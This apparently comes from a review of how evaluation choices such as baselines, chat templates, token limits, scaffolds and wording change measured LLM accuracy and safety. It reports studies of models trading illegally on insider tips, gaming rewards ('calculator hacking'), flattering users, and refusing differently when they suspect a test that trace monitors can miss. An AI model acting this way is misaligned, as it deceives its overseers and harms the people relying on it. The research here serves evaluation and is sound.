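gain = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy with a direct answer

The baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning is the model's direct answer. This can be hard to obtain because many models write out their working even when the prompt asks for only the answer. One commercial model's measured gain from reasoning was 2.7 percentage points with one kind of baseline and 16.0 with another. The chat template, the opening of the reply and the token limit can change results by even more.

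### Requested and forced baselines

For a requested baseline, the researcher asks the model for only the final answer but does not constrain its reply. For a forced baseline, she forces the model to answer as in the early-answering experiments, but without a partial trace.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that only four of 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline constrained the direct answer. The other 16 asked for the answer, showed examples with bare answers, or gave no instruction.

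They then tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered every question in three ways. For chain-of-thought, the prompt added "Let's think step by step". For the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For the forced baseline, the researchers opened the answer box in the model's reply and allowed 16 more tokens. They averaged the results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the results didn't depend on a single wording.

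When a prompt asked a Qwen model for only the answer to a question about dividing 10 by 2/3, the model first explained how to divide by a fraction and then answered correctly, using 84 tokens. When the researchers began the model's reply with an opened answer box, it wrote 12 tokens and got the answer wrong.

### Reasoning that nobody asked for

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it is longer than 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. They use w for the share of a model's requested answers that are long. On average, w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

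Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A language model judged 2,525 of the requested answers and found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones. It found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

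The wording of the request changes w a great deal. On GSM8K, nearly every answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". But forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings tested.

Switching off a model's thinking mode doesn't reliably stop it from reasoning in its reply. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models that have such a switch. With thinking off and no instruction to omit the working, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. Across all the models, an instruction to answer "directly without any reasoning" lowered the share of replies with explicit reasoning from 99.7% to 62%. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled.

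The form of the question also affects how often a model answers without reasoning. Lei and colleagues rewrote the same mathematics questions in three forms for Qwen3-32B, with thinking off. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 10.5% of the time when it chose among options, and never when it had to produce the answer itself. A requested baseline is therefore likely to contain more reasoning on open mathematics problems than on yes-or-no questions, so comparing the two would understate the relative gain from reasoning on mathematics. Some conclusions hold with either baseline. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, reasoning helped symbolic tasks 14.5 points more than language tasks with the requested baseline and 18.2 points more with the forced one.

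### One model, two gains

Ariel and colleagues ran Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, on the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers. They switched off its reasoning mode and used eight templates. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, 79% of the model's answers were long. The measured gain from reasoning was 2.7 points over the requested baseline (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points over the forced baseline (12.5 to 19.5).

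A short calculation connects the two figures. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then:

R = w · C + (1 − w) · F

C − R = (1 − w) · (C − F)

The gain over the requested baseline is thus the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max, this gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. Long answers therefore account for most of the difference between the two gains.

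The assumptions hold only roughly. On MATH-500, the 29 models' long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%, so the unrequested reasoning closed about 70% of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought answers. Models also tended to write long answers to harder questions. If reasoning helps more on those questions, the formula overstates the gain that remains on the others, which may be why it gives 3.4 rather than 2.7.

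### Which model gains more

Models differ widely in how often they reason when asked for a bare answer (w). If w were the same for every model, the choice of baseline would shrink all gains by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. Because w varies, the choice of baseline changes the order of about one pair of models in five. Changing only the prompt template reversed far fewer pairs, about 4–8% on the three main benchmarks.

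| Benchmark | Average w | Pairs that change order | Pairs out of order after multiplying by 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43% | 83 of 406 | 48 |
| MATH-500 | 43% | 84 of 406 | 24 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32% | 68 of 378 | 70 |
| HotpotQA | 37% | 84 of 406 | 88 |

Some of these reversals are not near-ties. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both baselines changed order. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, also had reversals in 9 of 45 comparisons.

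The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most from reasoning. On MATH-500, each extra point of forced accuracy went with 1.07 more points of gain over the forced baseline, so stronger models seemed to benefit much more. When both accuracy and gain were measured with the requested baseline, the figure was 0.03, or practically no relationship. Earlier work reported that chain-of-thought helps larger models more. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series with the requested baseline but in only four with the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with the requested baseline and eight with the forced one, so the bias doesn't always run in the same direction.

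The measured effect of five-shot prompting, which shows the model five solved questions before the real one, even changed sign depending on the baseline. On GSM8K, examples that gave only the answers lowered accuracy by 5.67 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 points in the forced one. The examples led the models to answer briefly, cutting w from 43.7% to 4.0%, which removed helpful reasoning in the requested baseline. The forced baseline already left no room for reasoning, so only the benefit of the examples remained.

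### Where the correction fails

Ariel and colleagues last tested their findings on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The two baselines disagreed there as often as elsewhere, but the correction didn't help. Many of the answers are long names, so an answer can run past 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. A limit of 64 tokens was no better, because most replies with reasoning were shorter than that. The median gain from reasoning was also only 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to reorder the models.

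On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction failed for a different reason. Short requested answers often lacked the required box, so strict scoring marked them wrong. With scoring that also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the correction lowered the number of misordered pairs from 85 to 47.

The formula also can't account for a reply opening that changes the answer by itself. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 questions when asked for the answer, so its two baselines should have been nearly equal. Even with lenient scoring, it was right 36.2% of the time when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply by opening the answer box.

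### Which baseline suits which use

The requested baseline is the right one for a team that will deploy its models with a request for the final answer, provided the team measures it with the wording it will use in deployment. It shows how much an instruction to reason improves scores in practice. For Qwen4-Max on these questions, the instruction adds only about 3 points, because the model already reasons most of the time without it.

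The forced baseline better measures how much written reasoning contributes, but starting the reply and cutting it short can also change the answer in other ways. The openings also differ between studies. Lei and colleagues began replies with "The answer is" and an open box but did not stop the model afterwards. Average accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.8% to 32.8% in the four models they tested this way. Some replies put reasoning inside the box or continued after it, and the scoring ignored any later correction. The 51-point drop therefore combines the loss of reasoning with the effect of having to commit to an answer first.

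Measuring gains against the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chain-of-thought on the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use it on only a third of its models and picks those that gain most. If the team deployed with requests but chose by forced gains, it gained 13.1 fewer points per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had chosen by requested gains. The opposite mistake reduced the gain by 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. Multiplying each forced gain by 1 − w removed most of the loss on mathematics, and 50 questions were enough to estimate w there. A team that doesn't yet know how it will deploy can split its trial between the two baselines, which limited the worst-case loss on all four benchmarks.

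This choice is becoming harder to avoid because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Evaluators can get a direct answer from these models only by asking for one or by writing its opening words themselves.

### An opening inherited from older test code

A researcher can also force a direct answer by accident. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and measured how much of their reasoning ability survived. For the coding tests, they adapted EvalPlus, an evaluation package whose code started every reply with a sentence beginning "Below is a Python script with a self-contained function". Its developers had designed this opening for models without a separate thinking stage. In a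 reasoning model's reply, the opening appears where the thinking would begin, so the model goes straight to writing code.

The reply opening would have biased the comparison. It puts the original reasoning model at a disadvantage by removing its thinking. It also pushes a model to write code even when safety training has damaged it so badly that it often refuses ordinary coding questions, so the test could hide the damage it was meant to measure.

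Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the reply opening and reworded the prompt slightly. They suspect the opening explains some odd scores in an earlier study, but they don't report accuracy with and without it, so the size of its effect in their tests is unknown.

### Thinking switched on by default

The reverse problem occurs when a researcher expects an immediate answer but the template lets the model think first. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random number and calculated the probability of each possible reply without sampling. With the default template, Qwen3-0.6B had a 0.99965 probability of beginning its reply with the tag that opens the thinking section. All the valid numbers together had a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

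This failure is easy to miss, because researchers usually rescale such probabilities so that they add up to 1:

rescaled P(n) = P(n) / total probability of all valid answers

The result looks like an ordinary distribution even when the total is nearly zero. Ansari therefore reports the total and discards the roughly one-tenth of results where it is below 10⁻⁴. Ballon and colleagues check for probability on tokens other than answer letters, which serves the same purpose.

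For the Qwen3 models, Ansari closed the thinking section in the template before measuring. This makes the measurement possible, but users have to select this setting themselves, so Ansari warns that the results may not carry over to the default mode.

### Token limits that cut reasoning off

A token limit can reverse the measured effect of thinking. Ariel and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of eight models and counted any unfinished output as wrong. On MATH-500, the models averaged 85.5% with a limit of 30,720 tokens, compared with 53.3% for their requested answers. Cutting the same outputs at 3,072 tokens, the limit for prompted chain-of-thought, lowered the average to 51.7% and changed the measured effect of thinking from +32 points to −2. The higher limit still cut off 12.8% of the outputs.

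Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, document a more extreme case. They were reproducing a method that tries to improve a model's answers without retraining it, by skipping some of its layers or running them twice. Following the original study, they allowed 50 tokens per answer and switched thinking off. They later gave the unmodified Qwen3-32B more room on questions at five levels of difficulty:

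| Setup | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, 50 tokens | 63.2% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| Unmodified, 512 tokens | 71.4% | 57.6% | 15.4% |
| Unmodified, 1,024 tokens | 71.6% | 70.6% | 37.0% |
| Layers changed, 50 tokens | 63.4% | 33.4% | 12.6% |

With a 50-token limit, the unmodified model often started to reason and ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. Changing the layers made the model answer first, which seemed to double its accuracy on the harder questions. But the modified model did far worse than the unmodified model with 1,024 tokens. The limit also distorted how difficult the questions appeared. The accuracy gap between levels 1 and 4 was 47 points at 50 tokens and only 1 point at 1,024.

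### Answer formats that models copy or ignore

In the study that Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced, the prompt called for the answer in a box and showed the format with the placeholder "ANSWER". Qwen3-8B copied this placeholder into the box in 43.8% of its replies. Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?", almost eliminated the copying and raised accuracy from 22.1% to 33.7%.

The original study had also trained a small network, called a router, to choose which layers to run for each question, and reported that it made models more accurate. When Westerhoff and colleagues ran the original search and prompt, the router helped only where the prompt had broken the answer format. Applying one fixed change of layers to every question helped more. With the worked example in the prompt, neither method improved accuracy on that set of questions, so the router's apparent gain came from repairing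 badly formatted answers rather than from choosing better computation for each question.

Formatting can inflate the measured gain from reasoning in the same way. When Ariel and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for direct answers to GSM8K questions, 81% of its replies gave the bare answer without the required box. Strict scoring counted these replies as wrong, which put the gain from chain-of-thought at 85.4 points. Accepting answers without the box reduced the gain to 56.8 points, so 28.6 points had come from the missing boxes.

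### Leaving out the chat template

Westerhoff and colleagues also had to decide whether to use each model's chat template. They compared the same prompt with and without it on 200 questions per model:

| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% |
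| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% |

All six models scored higher without the chat template, so the main experiments didn't use it. The drawback is that these are instruction-tuned models, and people who chat with such models do so through the template. Those users therefore don't encounter the highest-scoring setup.

The low scores with the template probably reflect the 50-token limit more than the template itself. In a chat, a model tends to explain its answer, and 50 tokens leave little room for that. Another prompt in the study used the template, gave no worked example and asked for no explanation. With that prompt, 91% of Qwen3-8B's replies contained no boxed answer, and its accuracy was 5.1%. Starting the reply for the model raised accuracy to 31.6%.

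Leaving the template out was not always best. In a larger comparison on 10,000 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 34.8% without the template and 51.4% with a prompt that used it and presented the worked example as an earlier exchange. The two prompts also differed in wording and scoring, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the template. But using a template clearly doesn't always lower the score by 39 points, as it did in the first comparison, and its effect depends on how it combines with the rest of the prompt.

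Westerhoff and colleagues had reasonable grounds for their decision. Without the template, the unmodified models scored closer to the original study's results, which matters for a reproduction. Removing format failures also made the experiment a cleaner test of whether the router chose better layers. Longer answers would have taken a lot of compute, because they tried up to 200 arrangements of layers per question. The comparison between modified and unmodified models is internally valid because both received the same prompt.

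The higher score can't justify a claim about ordinary use. Choosing the prompt that scores best under a tight limit favours prompts that make the model answer quickly, and skipping a layer may have a different effect when the model has room to explain. The researchers could check this by repeating a small part of the experiment with the chat template and a limit that almost no answer reaches.

### Losing the trace during fine-tuning

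Templates also affect training, and a model can stop producing reasoning traces before anyone tests it. Companies often fine-tune reasoning models on examples that contain a question and an answer but no trace. For these examples, the training software either inserts an empty thinking section or leaves the section out.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each on chemistry questions in both formats. They counted a reasoning trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and separable from the answer. They classed all other traces as empty, missing or truncated. The valid label covers only the structure of the trace, not whether the reasoning is correct or faithful.

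In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of valid traces on chemistry questions fell to 0% both with and without an empty thinking section, while accuracy rose to 50–57%. Judged by accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful. In Llama-R1-8B, 71% of traces remained valid with an empty thinking section and none without it. The models' default formats were not reliably the safer ones.

The damage could extend to other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B trained with its default format produced valid traces for only 60% of questions. Its accuracy was 98% on those and 80% overall, which implies about 53% on the rest. That gap may overstate the value of the trace, because the model may have skipped its reasoning more often on harder questions.

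Twist and colleagues also tried leaving the empty thinking section out of the training signal, so that training no longer rewarded the model for producing one. This preserved many more valid traces in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. In Llama-R1-8B, however, only 62% of traces on chemistry remained valid, compared with 71% when the empty section was part of the training signal. Training on traces written by a stronger model worked very well for Llama-R1-8B but badly for OLMo-3-7B, whose share of valid traces on GSM8K fell to 22%.

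A fine-tuned model can therefore fail a probe experiment simply because it no longer writes traces. In a hint test, a missing trace can't mention the hint, so it may count as concealment, as the base model's runaway text did in Dhoot's case study. Counting valid, empty, missing and truncated traces before scoring would show when this happens.

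## Do safety results hold when the wording or the surrounding system changes?

Templates and answer requests can change how accurate a model appears, and similar details can change how safe it appears. Researchers usually test safety by sending a fixed question straight to the model and scoring its reply, but deployed systems often add instructions and tools, have a critic review the answer, or split the task across several model calls.

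Average safety scores can stay about the same when the wording or scaffold changes, but the result for a particular model on a particular test often changes. Rewording can have an even larger effect than changing the scaffold. Testing a model on real conversations is the most direct way to find out what it will do in use, although this also works poorly when tools are involved.

### The same questions in four systems

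In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard tested six models from different developers on 2,617 questions in four setups, which gave 62,808 responses. He analysed all of them in the February 2026 version. In an October revision, he excluded 2,696, mainly because the wrong Gemini model had answered 2,000 questions.

The questions came from four sets. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A sycophancy set tests whether it sides with a user's stated opinion. The last set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether it refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. All but the last are multiple-choice.

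| Setup | What happens to the question | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model gets the question and options in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model gets the full question and can work in steps, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Critic | The model answers the full question, a second call reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls answer them without seeing the original, and a final call combines the results | 68.6% |

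A program extracted the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer. For the refusal questions, another model judged each reply after software had removed signs of which scaffold and model had produced it, which kept the judge from favouring a setup.

Gringras also ran equivalence tests. A difference may fail to reach statistical significance only because there is too little data, so an equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a margin fixed in advance, which here was 2 percentage points either way. ReAct and the critic each lowered safety by 0.8 points, and both passed. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

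The averages combine very different results. This table shows the change, in percentage points, when each model moved from direct questions to map-reduce:

| Model | All tests | Sycophancy set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | Excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 |

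On the sycophancy set, the average change was +0.4 points because the fall for Opus and the rise for Llama nearly cancelled out. That average is therefore not useful to someone deploying Opus in this scaffold.

The critic's small average effect is similarly misleading. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, and for the rest the correct choice is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the questions where "unknown" is correct, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the answerable ones. The critic apparently made the models choose "unknown" too often.

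Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. That comparison understates the importance of scaffolds, because benchmarks differ in difficulty, which alone adds a lot of variance, and scaffold effects with opposite signs cancel out. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four setups.

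### What happened to the answer options

Map-reduce caused its largest drop on TruthfulQA, where safe answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, but it raised scores on the refusal questions by 8.4 points. The multiple-choice format may explain this, because the model usually leaves out the answer options when it splits a question into parts. Gringras recorded the text of 423 worker calls, which answer the sub-questions, and found signs of answer options in only eight. A worker may therefore have to answer a BBQ question without being given "unknown" as a choice. The final call receives the options, but it also receives the workers' confident answers.

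To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker, on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions per model. The share of the loss that this recovered is:

recovery = (safe with options restored − safe with map-reduce) / (safe when asked directly − safe with map-reduce)

Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce and 186 with map-reduce when the options were restored, so restoring them recovered 29 of the 32 lost safe answers, or 91%. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama. The missing options therefore account for much of the loss in most of these models. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, because the restored version also told the workers to consider the options, and it came from a separate run.

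Whether this loss counts as a loss of safety depends on what the developer wants to know. The scaffold does produce worse answers to these questions. But the TruthfulQA score is the share of correct choices, and a model that picks a wrong option when it can no longer see the list hasn't become more prone to cause harm.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

Gringras next gave five of the models 220 questions, both with and without answer options. The table includes MMLU, a general-knowledge test, for comparison.

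| Test | With options | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed which model scored best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic when given answer options, scoring 57% against 42% for Opus, but Opus scored higher with open answers, at 75% against 60%.

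These gaps can't be attributed to format alone, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones. The BBQ result shows how much scoring can matter. In the February version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the BBQ gap was 16.2 points. The later correction raised the multiple-choice rate from 83.0% to 94.3% and left the open-answer rate at 99.2%.

The February version also concluded that scaffold effects vanish when the format stays the same, and that map-reduce had therefore mostly changed the measurement rather than the models' alignment. The experiment couldn't show this because its version of map-reduce gave every worker the full question, which left out the splitting step that had caused the problem. The October revision drops the conclusion and relies on the test with restored options.

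Scoring errors nearly produced other false findings. In a small comparison of commercial agent frameworks, a fallback rule that searched for a single capital letter counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. Gringras found the error by reading the raw replies, and fixing it reduced the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. On the refusal questions, keyword matching would have shown one of DeepSeek's results falling by 14.2 points, while scoring by the judging model showed it rising by 3.6.

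### The instructions inside the scaffold

A scaffold also adds its own wording. To separate the effect of wording from the effect of the number of calls, Gringras built three chains that each made four calls but gave different instructions, from minimal review to an aggressive check for bias or misconceptions. He ran them on 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions.

On BBQ, the minimal chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The aggressive bias check lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose answers were in the passage, to which the models more often replied "unknown". On TruthfulQA, the aggressive check for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six models, by up to 18.7 points. So on BBQ, what the reviewer was told to look for affected accuracy much more than the extra calls themselves.

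These results all come from fairly simple scaffolds, without document retrieval or outside tools. The tests cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals. It is unknown whether tests for deception or dangerous capabilities are equally sensitive. Gringras also built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

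### Rewording a temptation to break the law

Wording can matter just as much without a scaffold. In 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a model trades shares on behalf of a struggling company. A colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger and mentions that management would disapprove of using it. The scenario tests whether the model trades on the tip, which would be illegal.

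Researchers later wrote 36 variants that kept this dilemma but changed names, punctuation, layout or phrasing, and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b always refused to trade on the tip. The behavior of the other four, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-235B, varied greatly between variants. Three of them never broke the law under some wordings but broke it in 70–88% of runs under others.

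Even the name of the company had a large effect on Llama:

| Company name | Runs with illegal trades |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs, the standard error of each rate is at most about 3 points, so chance can't explain a 45-point gap. Changes in phrasing generally had larger effects than changes in names or layout. Some of the full rewrites also changed details that a careful trader might consider, such as how far the share had already fallen and how the colleague described the source of the tip, so their effects may not be due to wording alone. Changing the company names doesn't raise this problem.

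The original wording produced more violations than the variants did on average. The models may have seen the published scenario during training and learned to continue it as written, or the original phrasing may encourage trading. Either way, the best-known version of a test can be a poor guide to the behaviour it is meant to measure. The other three models refused consistently, which is reassuring for this scenario but doesn't show that their behaviour would be equally stable in one where they sometimes misbehave.

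### Twenty-six ways to rephrase a request

In July 2026, researchers ran a smaller experiment to find out which kinds of rewording matter. They had a model rewrite requests in 26 ways meant to preserve their meaning, from typos and formatting to changes of tone, sentiment and framing. They then compared 14 models on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects than surface ones, and more capable models to be less affected.

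Neither expectation held up. With a few exceptions, no type of rewording consistently raised or lowered scores across models and tests. The main exception was presenting the request as hypothetical, which made models more sycophantic. This effect was smaller in more capable models, though that trend came mostly from a few weak Llama models.

The experiment was too small to show that typos, formatting and tone are harmless. The honesty and persuasion tests used only two requests each, with four replies to each rewording. If a model behaves badly half the time, a rate based on eight replies has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 10 or 15 points. On the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score changed more when the researchers reworded the request than when they repeated the original. This fits the insider-trading results,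 where the effects were large but differed from model to model, so a consistent direction may be the wrong thing to look for.

### Do models refuse more on prompts that look like tests?

Wording may also affect a safety score by revealing that the prompt is a test. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) studies this in 32,170 runs across three phases.

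One phase used a collection of prompts from the evaluation company Apollo Research, each labeled as coming from a test or from ordinary use. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, received 100 prompts of each kind. They refused 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often on the test prompts, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six models.

The two kinds of prompt differ in more than how test-like they are. Test prompts are more likely to be about safety, and a request written to find out whether a model will help with something harmful ought to get more refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and never considers whether it is being tested. If a fifth of the test prompts are harmful and none of the ordinary ones are, its refusal rates will be:

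test prompts: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6%

ordinary prompts: 2%

The gap is 11.6 points even with no evaluation awareness, well within the range Jonnalagadda found. These shares are invented, but they show that the labels alone can't establish whether evaluation awareness causes the gap. Jonnalagadda acknowledges that topic, format and the amount of safety-related content could all explain the result, and describes it as predictive, not causal. Devbunova found the same problem in activation probes, which had learned to recognise the format of a test.

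### Keeping the request and changing the label

A better design keeps the request the same and changes only what the model is told about it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) did this with four models in six languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised the refusal rate by 13.8 points on harmful requests and 3.9 points on harmless ones. A milder note saying that a safety team would review the logs raised it by 7.1 and 1.8 points, respectively.

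The requests were identical, so the notes must have caused the change. But the notes mention safety as well as testing, and the stronger one also mentions a "red-team review", meaning a search for harmful behaviour. Those words might make a model more cautious, whether or not it would behave differently in a test it had recognised by itself.

Jonnalagadda also tested a note saying that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. On 297 safety-related prompts, Qwen3-235B refused 5.4 points more often with the note and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often. The other four models showed no clear change. When Jonnalagadda tested the note's three claims separately, none had a detectable effect, though for Qwen and Opus the three small estimates added up to roughly the effect of the whole note. Telling a model that it is being tested can therefore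 make it look more or less cautious than it is, depending on the model.

### Was the trace a warning sign?

If a model changes its behaviour because it suspects a test, it might mention that suspicion in its reasoning trace. Jonnalagadda first found apparent evidence of this in Qwen3-235B. The note seemed to raise refusals by 22 points more on prompts where it also led the model to mention testing than on other prompts. In a replication planned in advance, with new prompts, the difference was −1.7 points.

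Jonnalagadda concludes that the prompt predicted refusals better than the trace did, but the evidence for that comparison is weak. The 95% interval in the replication runs from −17.5 to +13.9 points, which includes an effect as large as the one for Apollo's labels. The two results also come from different phases, and Jonnalagadda did not examine whether mentions of testing explained the refusals in the phase with the labels.

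On prompts where the note did not change whether Qwen and Opus mentioned testing, it still changed how often both models refused. A monitor that searches traces for remarks about tests would have missed those changes. Jonnalagadda also cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed such remarks in the traces of eight open models and found little effect on behaviour. However, inserted remarks are off-policy text, and such text had much weaker effects than the model's own sentences in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues.

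Another approach is to rewrite test items so they look more like ordinary use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes software that does this while trying to preserve the items' meaning, and applies it to 371 role-playing items. The software uses an activation probe to estimate how realistic an item looks, so it depends on the probe responding to realism and not to format.

### Replaying real conversations

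Developers can test more directly by reusing what people have already asked their models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user message. The upcoming model then writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a predicted rate for each kind. After the release, the team measures the same rates in real use.

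The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In its main test, on GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The usual alternative to replaying conversations is a set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

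The method did less well against the simple baseline of assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. It was closer to the real rate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and was not better on average. Among behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer in 8 of 11 comparisons, but a developer doesn't know before the release which behaviours those will be. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so the previous model's rates would probably correlate strongly with the real rates too.

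The method's clearer advantage is realism. It uses prompts that people wrote, in their original proportions, so nobody has to guess which wording is typical. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. According to OpenAI, models don't seem able to tell the replayed conversations from real ones.

### What replayed conversations miss

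The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team measures error by this ratio, dividing the larger rate by the smaller.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. This removed any difference in what users were asking, but the largest errors remained. These came mostly from differences between the simulated system and the real one, such as tools that returned different results or relied on outside information that had since changed. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A safety estimate based on real prompts can therefore still be wrong if the system around the model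 is not reproduced accurately.

The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with file attachments, the coding agent Codex and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products. Scaffolds like the ones Gringras tested would normally run through an API. The team separately simulated agents inside OpenAI and got promising results when another model imitated the tools.

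Random samples can also miss rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in a million replies, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Deliberately difficult prompts are still necessary for finding such behaviour, though they can't show how often it will occur. Each simulation also covers only one reply, so it can miss harm that develops as the user responds to the model.

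Outside researchers can't normally see private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies to roughly 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were weaker than those from private data but still informative. People who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. The collection is also several years old, so it contains little of the long, tool-based work that models now do.

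## How should an evaluation prompt be checked before its results are trusted?

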